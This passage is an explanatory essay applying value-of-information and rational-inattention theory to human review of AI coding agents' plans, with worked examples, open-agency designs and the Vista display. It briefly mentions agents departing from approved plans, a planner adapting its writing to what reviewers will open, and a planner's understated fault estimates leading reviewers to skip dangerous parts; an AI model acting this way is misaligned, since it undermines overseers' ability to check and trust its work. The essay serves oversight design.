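# Rational inattention and the value of information in reviewing AI plans

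## The reviewer's decision and the shortage of attention

Reviewing an AI plan means deciding whether to let an AI system carry out the steps it has proposed. Such plans can be long, and the reviewer usually has other work waiting. Two bodies of theory can guide how the reviewer uses limited reading time. Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, measures the value of each detail by its chance of changing the decision. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, assumes that people cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt explain in *Rational Inattention* (2023), a review of the field.

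The reviewer is the person who approves or rejects a plan. The planner is the AI system that writes the plan and usually its summary. The verdict is the reviewer's final choice.

### A coding agent waits for approval

Coding agents are AI systems that search code, run commands and edit files with little supervision. Several have a "plan mode". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in this mode reads files, explores and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to a similar feature, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

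Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, gave sixteen developers two tasks that called for a plan. One was to let users of Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager, undo deletions. Deleted bookmarks had to move to a trash folder and stay out of every view and search until restored. The work touched the database, the programming interface and the screens. One plan that a developer accepted kept trashed bookmarks in the search index and marked them with a deletion date. Another introduced a shared layer of code so that the agent would not have to change 83 places separately. None of the developers had seen the code before, and each had to decide when the agent could go ahead on its own. With the agents' ordinary plan modes, review and revision took an average of 8.2 minutes, including the time the agent spent rewriting.

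A plan is a written proposal for a series of actions that the planner has not yet taken. Felder and colleagues point out that it has two readers, the agent that will do the work and the developer who reviews it. The agent needs every file name and command, but the developer needs only enough to judge whether the change is right, so much of a plan's length is of no use to the developer.

A part of a plan is any piece that the reviewer can read or skip on its own. Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, includes a short sample plan with four parts: the files that change, the order of work, the risks, and the proof that the change works. The risks take up one line, on a system that the new page relies on. It accepts only 50 requests a second, so the page must store results instead of fetching them each time. A reviewer with half a minute would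 do better to spend it on that line than on the list of files.

A summary can replace the full plan or leave it available underneath. Waypoint, the review tool that Felder and colleagues built, does the latter. The agent keeps the scope, assumptions, decisions and acceptance tests visible and folds the implementation detail into blocks that the reviewer can open. Felder and colleagues observe that ordinary plans don't show which parts need the developer's attention.

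A fault is something in a plan that would cause a loss if the agent carried out the plan. Some faults are hard to see in the text even with careful reading. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that overlooked a network restriction, recorded deep in another team's wiki, that made the proposed design impossible. A reviewer who did not know about the restriction might have seen nothing wrong with the plan.

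### Separating the planner from the judge

Plan mode pauses between planning and acting. Some researchers would build far more capable AI systems around the same pause. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, calls his version the "open agency" model and contrasts it with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may be hidden from inspection. In an open agency, several generative models propose plans for a goal that people supply as a prompt. Other systems criticise and compare the proposals, and still others carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with budgets, schedules and monitoring.

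Drexler gives several reasons for the division. Generative models produce many candidates and users routinely discard most of them, so rejecting a plan is ordinary. A plan that one system writes and another executes must also be explicit, and people can often read it too. He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." He sees little to gain from merging planning, decision, execution and auditing into one opaque process for a task like building a factory. A later restatement, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, leaves the choice among plans to humans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs. The researcher davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His Safeguarded AI programme has since largely replaced that draft, though he still regards the programme as an open agency architecture.

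All these designs depend on someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Separating the roles gives the reviewer a chance to refuse a plan, but not the time or knowledge to decide well. AI critics can do some of the reading, but someone must then read their critiques. The separation may also be weaker than it looks, because Drexler is describing roles, and one model could fill several of them. In the Karakeep study, the model that wrote each plan also carried it out.

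### Two errors with unequal costs

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that carrying out a sound plan gains 10, carrying out a faulty one loses 90, and rejecting either one changes nothing.

| Verdict | Plan is sound | Plan is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −90 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer can make two mistakes. Approving a faulty plan loses 90, and rejecting a sound one forgoes 10, so the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second.

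Which verdict is better depends on the fault rate, the probability before any reading that the plan has a fault. Call it p. The expected payoff of approving is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 90 = 10 − 100p

At a fault rate of 5%, approval is worth 5 on average, and at 20% it is worth −10. The two verdicts break even at 10%, so a reviewer with these payoffs should reject even a plan with an 85% chance of being sound. For any gain G and loss L, the break-even fault rate is G / (G + L).

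The threshold depends heavily on the loss a fault would cause. If the developer can easily undo a bad change, so that the loss is only 10, approval is worthwhile up to a fault rate of 50%. If the loss would be 990, the threshold falls to 1%.

Rejection also rarely ends the work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's approval prompt offers two forms of approval, one of which lets the user check each edit, and an option to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. If sending the plan back is worth 4 on average after allowing for the delay, approval has to be worth more than 4 instead of more than 0, and the break-even rate drops from 10% to 6%. Checking each edit raises the break-even rate, because it can catch a fault before the whole loss has happened.

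The model leaves out a good deal, including the varying sizes of real faults and the possibility that an agent departs from a plan after the reviewer has accepted it, as happened several times in the Karakeep study. The 10 and the 90 are best understood as averages over what the agent ends up doing.

### Belief before and after reading

A reviewer's prior belief is the probability, before reading a plan, that it is faulty, and the posterior belief is the probability after reading. Suppose the prior is 5%, perhaps because five in every hundred earlier plans proved faulty, and the reviewer looks through the assumptions for an unsupported claim. Suppose too that 60% of faulty plans and 10% of sound plans contain such a claim.

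Out of 1,000 plans, 50 are faulty, and 30 of those contain an unsupported claim. Of the 950 sound plans, 95 contain one. The reviewer therefore finds an unsupported claim in 125 plans, of which 30 are faulty, so the posterior belief that such a plan is faulty is 30/125, or 24%. The other 875 plans include 20 faulty ones, which gives a posterior of 2.3%. With a threshold of 10%, the reviewer should reject the plans with an unsupported claim and approve the rest. Without reading the assumptions, the reviewer would have approved every plan, so the presence of an unsupported claim is a decisive detail, meaning one that could change the verdict.

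Many details are informative but wouldn't change the reviewer's decision. If half of all faulty plans and 30% of sound ones had confusing section headings, seeing such headings would raise the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a plan is faulty from 5% to about 8%. Not seeing them would lower it to about 3.6%, and the reviewer would approve the plan either way.

A reviewer's posterior beliefs must average to the prior. Here, reading raises the reviewer's suspicion to 24% for one plan in eight and lowers it to 2.3% for the other seven, and the weighted average is the prior of 5%. A reviewer who expects reading to raise his or her suspicion on average should already be more suspicious.

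Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a question with two possible answers it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before the toss. A bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, since a guess of heads is right more often than not, and a coin with two heads has none. The plan with a 5% fault rate has 0.29 bits. After the reviewer checks the assumptions, the figure is 0.80 bits if an unsupported claim turned up and 0.16 if none did, for an average of 0.24. Reading has removed about 0.05 bits on average, although in one case out of eight it left the reviewer less certain than before. Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the general result from the curvature of the entropy function: learning that moves beliefs at all lowers expected entropy.

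Many models of rational inattention use this expected fall in entropy to measure how much attention it takes to learn something. It is an incomplete guide to what is worth knowing because it depends only on probabilities. A possible spelling mistake and a possible loss of the database have the same entropy if they are equally likely. Entropy is also highest at a fault rate of 50%, whereas the reviewer's verdict in the example changes at 10%.

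### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, described the shortage of attention in a 1971 essay, extracts of which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints. Just as a large population of rabbits makes lettuce scarce, he argued, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and invited his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them once they counted the hours spent reading it. This matters for AI plans because an AI planner can add ten pages with almost no effort, while the reviewer has to spend time reading them.

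Simon also described a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry bought much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials could read the larger volume of messages (quoted in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). Simon's test for any new office or computer was whether it absorbs more information than it produces. A summary passes if the reviewer can read it in place of most of the plan, but not if he or she has to read both, since it then adds to the reading.

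Martin Shubik, who spoke on the same panel as Simon, thought that detail could deceive, since one can easily swindle unwary stockholders by supplying footnotes they do not understand. Karl Deutsch, the other speaker, worried about filters. He wanted organisations to keep some redundancy so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something relevant. The planner's summary is such a bottleneck if it is all the reviewer sees.

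Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, treat attention as "a scarce, rivalrous mental resource" and define it by selection, since a person who gives it to some information withholds it from the rest. "Rivalrous" means that a reviewer cannot give the same minutes to both the database changes and the security settings. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz cite an early experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people worked on two tasks at once and earned nothing unless they did the main one perfectly. The participants kept up their performance on the main task and gave the other only their spare capacity, which suggests that people can direct attention according to what is at stake. They caution that attention is strictly a bundle of separate capacities, but consider a single resource a reasonable simplification for most economic purposes. Theories that value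 all attention at a single rate rely on this simplification.

### When to stop at the summary, and where to read on

A reviewer with a break-even fault rate and limited time must decide whether a summary is enough to settle the verdict and, if it isn't, which parts of the plan to read closely. Sometimes even the summary is unnecessary. Rubber-stamping means approving a plan without reading enough for the verdict to depend on its contents. Although it sounds like negligence, it is the best available choice under the payoffs above if only 2% of plans are faulty and nothing the reviewer could find in a few minutes would raise the estimated chance of a fault above 10%.

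Researchers can use theory to derive the best way for a reviewer to read when they know the reviewer's payoffs and beliefs and how much effort reading takes. Theory also shows which of these quantities matter most, but researchers have to get the values elsewhere. In simulations, they can test a reading rule on thousands of artificial plans with faults they placed themselves, and see how well it works when the reviewer's estimates are wrong. The results depend on how closely the artificial plans resemble real ones. In experiments, people act as reviewers while researchers plant faults and assign summaries or time limits at random, so the researchers can tell what made a verdict better or worse. The sessions are usually short, with little at stake for the participants. Researchers can also observe reviewers at work, with real stakes, fatigue and habits formed over months. But a fault nobody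 noticed may never be recorded, so researchers can often count approvals much more easily than mistakes.

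## Calculating whether a part of a plan is worth reading

Reading part of a plan can improve the outcome only if it might change what the reviewer does. The value of information is the expected payoff of reading first and then deciding, minus the expected payoff of deciding now. The part is worth reading if that value outweighs the time and effort of reading it.

The formulas come from business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out how much a manager should spend on sampling before making a choice, such as whether to accept a batch of parts with an unknown share of defects. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. No real source could be worth more than the clairvoyant, so this amount is the most the company should spend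 on learning about that bid.

### Perfect, sample and partial information

The plan in the earlier example gains 10 if it is sound and loses 90 if it is faulty, with a fault rate of 5%. Approving it unread is worth 5 on average. A reviewer who always knew whether a plan was faulty would approve only the sound ones, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

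In the general formula, θ stands for the facts about the plan that affect the payoff, and u is the payoff, which depends on θ and the verdict. E is an average over the reviewer's beliefs, and max picks the better verdict.

value of perfect information = E[max u] − max E[u]

In the first term, the reviewer learns the facts before choosing a verdict, while in the second, the reviewer must choose one verdict without knowing them and accept the average result.

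Reading seldom settles everything. It usually yields some evidence, z, that raises or lowers the probability of a fault. Raiffa and Schlaifer, whose evidence came from samples, called its worth the value of sample information:

value of sample information = E[max E(u | z)] − max E[u]

Here E(u | z) is the expected payoff under the posterior belief. In the earlier example, the reviewer checked the assumptions and found an unsupported claim in 125 of 1,000 plans. Approving those 125 would gain 950 from the 95 sound plans and lose 2,700 from the 30 faulty ones, so rejecting them avoids a net loss of 1,750. Averaged over all 1,000 plans, the check is worth 1.75 per plan. Checking for confusing section headings is worth nothing because it never changed the verdict.

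Careful reading may remove all of a reviewer's uncertainty about one part of a plan and leave the other parts as uncertain as before. Analysts call this partial perfect information. The formula is the same, except that θ₁, the facts about the part the reviewer reads, replaces z.

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of sampling from its value to get the net gain, which makes sense only if the reviewer can express both in the same unit. They suggest asking how much the decision maker would pay to avoid each nuisance. In their example, a clinic director measures everything, including a drug's side effects, in patients cured. A developer might use hours of work.

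They also derive an upper limit on the value of reading, which is easier to calculate than the value of reading any particular part. Since no evidence is worth more than perfect information, the reviewer should never expect to spend more than 4.5 on this plan. If the reviewer checks the assumptions and finds no problem, the probability of a fault falls to 2.3% and further reading can be worth at most 2.1. If the reviewer finds an unsupported claim, rejection becomes the better verdict, but it would be a mistake 76% of the time, so the limit rises to 7.6. A suspicious finding is therefore a reason to keep reading if there is time, and otherwise to reject the plan.

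The value of perfect information can also be used to measure uncertainty in a way that takes the stakes into account. With these payoffs, it equals 90p when the fault rate p is at most 10% and 10(1 − p) above that, so it is highest at the reviewer's threshold, unlike entropy. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) study measures of this kind, each based on how much a decision-maker loses by not knowing the facts. They show that when the measures of uncertainty and information come from the same decision, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information. In the example, checking the assumptions lowers the average value of perfect information from 4.5 to 2.75, and the check is worth exactly the difference, 1.75.

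### Good's theorem

Philosophers spent decades looking for a reason why more information can't hurt, though it may seem obvious. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem to C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes, and to a later challenge by A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that a champion will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. If both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, the problem is to explain why someone betting on the horse should prefer the second.

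In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good considered a Bayesian, meaning a person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. He showed that if making an observation does not itself reduce the payoff, this person's expected payoff from observing and then choosing is at least as high as from choosing at once.

The proof compares an informed person, who takes the best action for each possible result of the observation, with an uninformed person, who must take the same action whatever the result. Choosing the best action for each result and adding up the payoffs gives at least as much as choosing one action for the whole sum. The two totals are equal only if a single action is best for every result, and then the observation is worth nothing.

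Others proved this result before Good. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, showed that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation in a two-page note, published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Leonard Savage published an independent proof in 1954. Torsell also lists Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published two closely related arguments in 1931.

One possible objection to Good's proof is that it is about evidence a person could go and get, while Ayer asked about evidence a person already has. Good replied that evidence already in hand is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. A folded section of a plan is such a record. The reviewer has it as soon as the plan arrives but learns something only on opening it, so the theorem applies if opening and reading it takes practically no time or effort.

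The theorem also assumes that the observation does not affect the payoffs. This is reasonable for a reviewer considered alone, but it may fail if the planner writes differently once it can predict which parts the reviewer will open.

Another limitation is that the gain is only what the reviewer expects, given his or her own beliefs. In one argument, Hosiasson assumed that the probabilities guiding a series of bets match the actual frequencies of the events, and showed that a person with more evidence ends up with at least as much. In another, she dropped this assumption and could conclude only that the person expects to. If the reviewer's beliefs are wrong, a check that he or she expects to help can do harm. Suppose the reviewer believes that unsupported claims are six times as common in faulty plans as in sound ones, when in fact 10% of both contain one. Of 1,000 plans, the reviewer then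 rejects 5 faulty and 95 sound ones, which saves 450 and forgoes 950. The reviewer expected the check to add 1.75 per plan, but it resulted in a loss of 0.5 per plan.

### Comparing two sources of information

Good compared having an observation with not having it. A reviewer who has time for only one of two summaries or checks needs to know which is better. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell established when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker.

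One source of information is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other's output alone, by dropping detail or adding noise. Blackwell proved that one source is worth at least as much as a second in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs and prior beliefs, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

A summary that the planner writes from the plan alone is a garbling of the plan. If reading took no effort, no reviewer could do better with such a summary than with the whole plan, so the case for using one depends entirely on how much effort reading takes. If the planner adds something that isn't in the plan, such as the result of a test it ran while planning, the summary is no longer a garbling, and reading both can be worth more than reading the plan alone.

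Most pairs of sources are not related in this way, and which is better depends on the stakes. Suppose the reviewer could look for a missing rollback step instead of unsupported claims, and that 95% of faulty plans and 40% of sound ones lack such a step. As before, 5% of all plans are faulty and a sound plan gains 10.

| Check | Faulty plans it flags | Sound plans it flags | Value if a fault loses 90 | Value if a fault loses 990 |
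|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 60% | 10% | 1.75 | 0 |
| Missing rollback steps | 95% | 40% | 0.48 | 3.23 |

When a fault loses 90, the reviewer approves by default, and the first check is better because it wrongly stops few sound plans. When a fault loses 990, the reviewer rejects by default and approves only if the chance of a fault is below 1%. A plan without unsupported claims still has a 2.3% chance of being faulty, so the first check can't justify approval. A plan with all its rollback steps has a 0.4% chance, which is low enough.

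Writing the best short summary therefore requires knowing what is at stake for its reader. A planner that always reports the same few things will serve some reviewers well but give others no useful information.

### When a summary is sufficient

The formula for sample information leads directly to a test of whether a summary is enough. Suppose the reviewer has read the summary and would approve. Let V(s) be the expected payoff of approving if the unread detail turns out to contain s, with rejection worth 0. Reading on helps only in the cases where V(s) is negative, since there the reviewer would reject and avoid the loss. The value of reading on is therefore

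E[max(0, −V(s))]

No term in this average is negative, so the average is zero only if every term is zero. For a reviewer who would approve after reading the summary, the detail therefore has no value if nothing it could contain would make rejection better. For a reviewer who would reject, the same reasoning applies with V(s) in place of −V(s), and the detail has no value if nothing it could contain would make approval better. In both cases, the summary is sufficient if nothing the detail could contain would change the verdict.

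The test depends on what the reviewer thinks the detail might contain before reading it. Reading a section on database changes may have been the right decision even if the section proves harmless, just as insuring a house may have been worthwhile even if it never burns down.

Statisticians use "sufficient" in a stricter sense. Raiffa and Schlaifer define a sufficient statistic as a summary that leads to the same posterior distribution as the full data. For a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, the numbers of successes and failures are sufficient, and their order adds no information. Few summaries of plans could meet this standard. But a reviewer with a 10% threshold doesn't need to know whether the probability of a fault is 2% or 6%, so a much cruder summary can be sufficient for the verdict.

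A crude summary works only for reviewers with similar stakes. Suppose the planner writes "low risk" whenever it puts the probability of a fault below 5%. A reviewer who trusts the label and reads only parts with a fault probability above 10% can skip the part, but a reviewer with a threshold of 1% can't tell whether to read it. Raiffa and Schlaifer made a similar complaint about scientific reports that state only whether a result was significant at some fixed level, because a reader facing a different decision cannot recover the numbers he or she needs. They wanted authors to report the sufficient statistics and add their own conclusions if they wished. Similarly, a planner could give the probability of a fault in each part and the loss it would cause.

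### A plan with three parts

Suppose a plan has three parts and gains 12 if it works. Part A might be a database change that could destroy records, part B a change to the search function, and part C the layout of a settings page. Faults in the three parts are independent, the losses they cause add up, and reading a part carefully always reveals whether it has a fault. The reviewer can only approve or reject the whole plan.

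| Part | Fault rate | Loss | Expected loss | Entropy (bits) | Value of reading this part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.29 | 4.65 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 4 | 0.72 | 2.80 |
| C | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Approving the plan unread is worth 12 − 5 − 4 − 1 = 2.

If the reviewer finds a fault in A, approval would be worth 12 − 100 − 4 − 1 = −93, so the reviewer rejects the plan. If A is sound, its expected loss of 5 disappears and approval is worth 7. Reading A therefore gives an expected payoff of 0.95 × 7 = 6.65, which is 4.65 better than approving the plan unread. The same calculation for B gives 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, an improvement of 2.8. Reading C has no value, because approval would still be worth 1 if C had a fault and the reviewer would approve either way. Yet C is the part most likely to have a fault and the one the reviewer is most uncertain about, so ranking the parts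 by entropy would put C first and A last, the reverse of their order by value.

Now let reading A cost 1 and reading B cost 2. Each is worth its cost if it is the only part read. But once A has proved sound, reading B is worth only 1.8, less than its cost. Before A was read, rejecting a plan with a fault in B also avoided the expected loss of 5 from A, and once A is known to be sound, there is no such loss to avoid. The best policy is to read A, reject the plan if A has a fault, and otherwise approve it without reading B. Its net value, including the plan's payoff, is 5.65, which is 3.65 more than approving the plan unread. Reading B first, and then A if B is sound, gains almost as much over approving unread, at 3.56.

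Reading all three parts, or just A and B, would be worth 6.36 before costs. The separate values of A and B add up to 7.45, so summing separate values can overstate the value of reading a plan.

Two parts can also be worth reading together when neither is worth reading alone. Suppose the plan gains only 4. Approving it unread would be worth −6, so the reviewer rejects it by default. If A proves sound, approval is worth −1, and if B proves sound, it is worth −2. Neither finding alone can reverse the rejection, so a reviewer who values the parts one at a time will conclude that neither is worth reading. But if both prove sound, which happens 76% of the time, approval is worth 3, so reading both is worth 0.76 × 3 = 2.28 before subtracting the effort of reading.

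At the costs above, reading both parts would still not be worthwhile, since even a reviewer who stops at the first fault would incur an average cost of about 2.8. If reading cost half as much, it would be worthwhile, and it would be best to start with B, which is more likely to have a fault and so to end the reading early. A reviewer who ranked the parts separately would miss this too.

Checking every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical because a plan with 20 parts has more than a million. The value of perfect information partly helps, since reading any combination can't be worth more than that. With a gain of 4, this ceiling is 2.28, so something in the plan could matter even though each part appears worthless on its own. If the ceiling is too low to justify the effort of reading even the easiest part, the reviewer can stop without checking any combinations.

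These calculations all assume a fixed cost for reading each part. In many models of rational inattention, the reviewer instead chooses how precisely to read and incurs a Shannon cost, proportional to the expected reduction in entropy.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time when faults can be repaired

A reviewer who finds a fault can often have the planner fix it and then approve the plan. Finding a fault then prevents the loss it would cause, whatever the other parts contain, so even the fault in C becomes worth finding. The reviewer then has to decide how to divide the available time among the parts.

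Bernard Koopman worked on this kind of problem for the US Navy during the Second World War. The navy had limited hours to search several areas where a submarine might be. Searching an area for longer raises the chance of finding a submarine if one is there, but each extra hour adds less than the one before.

Suppose the reviewer has 20 minutes, repairs are free, and t minutes spent on a part find an existing fault with probability 1 − exp(−t/10). Ten minutes would find 63% of faults and twenty would find 86%. The losses the reviewer can avoid are the expected losses of 5, 4 and 1. Spending t minutes on a part with avoidable loss K saves K(1 − exp(−t/10)) on average, and the next minute saves at a rate of

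(K/10) exp(−t/10)

The reviewer should spend each minute on the part where it would save the most. In the best division, all the parts that get any time have equal marginal returns, and a part gets none if its first minute would return less. For A and B, this means 5 exp(−t_A/10) = 4 exp(−t_B/10), so A should get 10 ln(5/4) = 2.2 minutes more than B. With 20 minutes to divide, A gets 11.1 and B gets 8.9. The next minute on either would then return 0.16. The first minute on C would return only 0.10, so C gets none.

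This division saves 5.7 of the plan's expected loss of 10. Splitting the time equally among the three parts saves 4.9, and spending all of it on A saves 4.3. Dividing it in proportion to the avoidable losses, which gives C two minutes, saves 5.5. Finding the exact optimum therefore matters little here, as long as most of the time goes to A and B.

The reviewer spends no time on C in this case because time is short, but would spend some with more than about 30 minutes. When the reviewer could only approve or reject, C was not worth reading however much time was available.

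The detection formula assumes that a fault which has gone unnoticed for ten minutes is as likely to be found in the next minute as it was in the first. It also assumes that enough reading would reveal any fault. But no amount of reading the plan would reveal a fault like the network restriction recorded in another team's wiki. If half of A's faults are of this kind, the loss that reading can avoid falls from 5 to 2.5, and the best division becomes 7.6 minutes for A and 12.4 for B. The part with the largest possible loss then no longer deserves the most reading. Testing that part, or asking someone who knows the system, may be a better use of the time.

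### Drug appraisal

Health economists use the same formulas when a health service has to adopt or reject a new treatment. They assign each uncertain input, such as the treatment's effect, its side effects or the cost of later care, a range of values with probabilities. A computer draws thousands of combinations and calculates the net benefit of adoption for each. To find the value of learning one input, the analysts fix it at each value it might take, average the net benefit over the other inputs, and see which choice is better. If the better choice never changes, learning that input has no value, however uncertain it is.

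A variation on Raiffa and Schlaifer's example of a clinic director shows the arithmetic. Suppose the old drug cures 60% of patients. The new one cures either 58% or 74%, with equal probability, and the director thinks its side effects are as bad as curing 5% fewer patients. The new drug is equivalent on average to a cure rate of 66 − 5 = 61%, so the director would adopt it. If the true rate is 58%, adopting it loses the equivalent of 7 cures per hundred patients. Learning the true rate first would avoid this loss half the time, so it is worth 3.5 cures per hundred patients, or 350 for a population of 10,000. The director may also be unsure whether the side effects should count as 4.5 or 5.5. The director would adopt the new drug in either case, so a study of the side effects alone would be worth nothing.

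Analysts compare such figures with the cost of a trial, or with the number of patients it would keep waiting, to decide which research to commission and how large a trial should be. The effort is reasonable because one appraisal may affect thousands of patients. A reviewer with a single plan and ten minutes can't spend an hour calculating what to read. But a team that receives many similar plans could do the calculation once and adopt a rule, for example that somebody always reads the database changes and nobody needs to read the layout.

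### A display for Mission Control

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, applied the theory to people who had to decide in seconds or minutes. Flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center watched the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems on screens crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to choose between continuing, stopping, and redirecting fuel to other engines. Continuing might destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, and stopping too early might force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. The situation could get worse while the engineer read everything on the screen.

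The researchers built a probabilistic model of the engines, including the ways in which sensors fail. The model had access to all the data, so the researchers had to decide what to show the engineer. They defined the "expected value of revealed information" by comparing the action that looks best given what is already on the screen with the action that looks best once the screen also shows the additional item. The comparison uses the probabilities based on all the data. If the action doesn't change, the value is zero. A further version subtracts the loss caused by the delay while the engineer reads.

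Unlike the ordinary value of information, this measure can be negative, because the display system already has the item's content when it calculates the value. Good's theorem concerns a person who does not yet know what the observation will show. Suppose a broken sensor reports a dangerous pressure while the engine is fine. Showing that reading alone could lead the engineer to stop a safe burn, so its value would be negative. Showing it with the trend data that reveal the broken sensor would avoid this. An AI planner that writes its own summary is in the same position as the display system, since it has the detail before it decides what to leave out.

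In general, finding the best display requires searching all combinations of data. Horvitz and Barry proposed simpler approximations, such as valuing one item or cluster at a time, or looking only a few steps ahead. They also suggested a display rule that applies the sufficiency test by showing the smallest set of data that leads to the same action as the full set, while letting engineers call up anything else they wanted.

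They worked on several versions of the system, called Vista. In the first, each subsystem had a compact summary that expanded when the model detected a problem, and the summaries stayed in fixed positions so that engineers could find them quickly. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes how the second version brought these methods into a workstation. It went into service in 1993, with lists of possible faults ranked by probability and actions ranked by expected payoff. The value of revealed information was added later, in a prototype of the third version, to determine which data to highlight in colour.

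Horvitz and Barry report that engineers and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but not whether the engineers made better or faster decisions. Vista is therefore evidence mainly that people can build such a display and like using it.

The system also depended on experts' model of a machine they understood well. For less experienced users, the researchers needed a second model of what a trainee would conclude from the data, which expert trainers made by removing the finer distinctions from the first. They were concerned about how much work this took. Reviewers of AI plans usually have no independent model of the plan. If the planner supplies one, it decides both what is in the plan and what the reviewer needs to know about it.

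### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations need fault rates and losses. The planner could estimate them for each part, but relying on its estimates alone is risky. In the three-part plan, reading A is worth 93 times A's fault rate, as long as that rate is below 7%. If the planner reported a rate of 1%, reading A would seem to be worth 0.93, which is less than its cost of 1, and the reviewer would skip the most dangerous part of the plan.

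Raiffa and Schlaifer argued that the decision whether to collect evidence must depend heavily on prior beliefs, because the evidence that might correct those beliefs hasn't been collected yet. They called forming the best possible prior a "vital and unavoidable responsibility of the decision maker".

A rough estimate of the fault rate may be enough, however. Reading A is worthwhile at any fault rate between 1.1% and 86%. Above 7%, the reviewer would reject the plan if they hadn't read A, so the reason to read it is to find out whether approval is safe. The reviewer doesn't need to know whether the rate is 3% or 10%, only that it isn't very close to zero or very high.

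Records of earlier plans can often settle that much. Suppose that 2 of 48 earlier plans had a fault in the part that corresponds to A. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare the conclusions that people with very different prior beliefs would draw from such data. Someone who initially considered all fault rates equally likely would now expect a rate of 6%. Someone who was initially almost certain that the rate was close to either zero or 100% would now expect 4.2%, and A is worth reading at either rate.

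If none of the 48 plans had a fault, the first person would expect a rate of 2% and should read A, while the second would expect 0.02% and should skip it. Prior beliefs therefore matter most when the record is clean, and a good planner tends to produce a clean record. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.1%, a reviewer would need about 280 similar plans in a row from the same planner without a fault, and someone would have to have noticed any faults. If people discover only half of all faults, the true rate is twice the recorded one. Researchers can also use data on past reviews to directly estimate the value of reading.

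A reviewer who cannot settle on one set of probabilities can use a worst-case version of the sufficiency test. The reviewer gives each part a range of fault rates that includes every rate that seems plausible. The summary is sufficient if the same verdict is best for every rate in the range and everything the unread detail might contain. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the same situation in statistics, where sometimes every prior that a person is willing to consider leads to the same action, so there is no need to choose among them.

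Part C passes this test because approving the plan would be worth 1 even if C were certain to have a fault. The reviewer can therefore skip C without knowing its fault rate, as long as A's fault rate is no higher than 6% and B's is no higher than 20%. If the reviewer has read A and found it sound, B's fault rate could be as high as 50%.

Part A cannot pass the worst-case test, because a fault there would always change the verdict. Skipping A therefore needs some other justification, though A may still not be worth reading. If the highest plausible fault rate for A is below 7%, the reviewer can calculate the value of reading A at that rate, and skip A if even that value does not justify the effort. The worst-case test is cautious by design, so a reviewer who treated every conceivable fault as plausible would have to read nearly everything.

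The test becomes much easier to pass if something limits the loss. Suppose the team makes a backup before the agent runs the plan, so that a fault in A would cause a loss of 6 instead of 100. Approval would then be worth 1 even if A were certainly faulty, so reading A would have no value for the verdict. The reviewer now has to trust the backup, but checking that it works may take much less time than checking a database change, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how often the planner makes mistakes.

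## How much a reviewer reads when attention is costly

A reviewer can skim a section, read one paragraph twice or search for a single command, and so chooses both what to learn and how sure to be about it.

The economist Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news that anyone could look up. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, much as a telephone line carries a limited number of bits per second. Most later models replace this hard limit with a penalty, λ, for each unit of information, so a person can attend more closely when more is at stake. A hard limit also implies a λ. If a reviewer has one afternoon for a pile of plans, λ is the value of a little more attention to the rest of the pile, and it rises as the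 pile grows.

### Choosing a way of reading

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the theory to choices among a few options. Their model has two stages. The reviewer first chooses a way of reading, which determines how likely a sound plan and a faulty plan are to leave each possible impression. The reviewer then reads, forms a posterior belief from the impression, and gives whichever verdict has the higher expected payoff. Any way of reading is allowed as long as the posterior beliefs average to the prior, but it has a Shannon cost:

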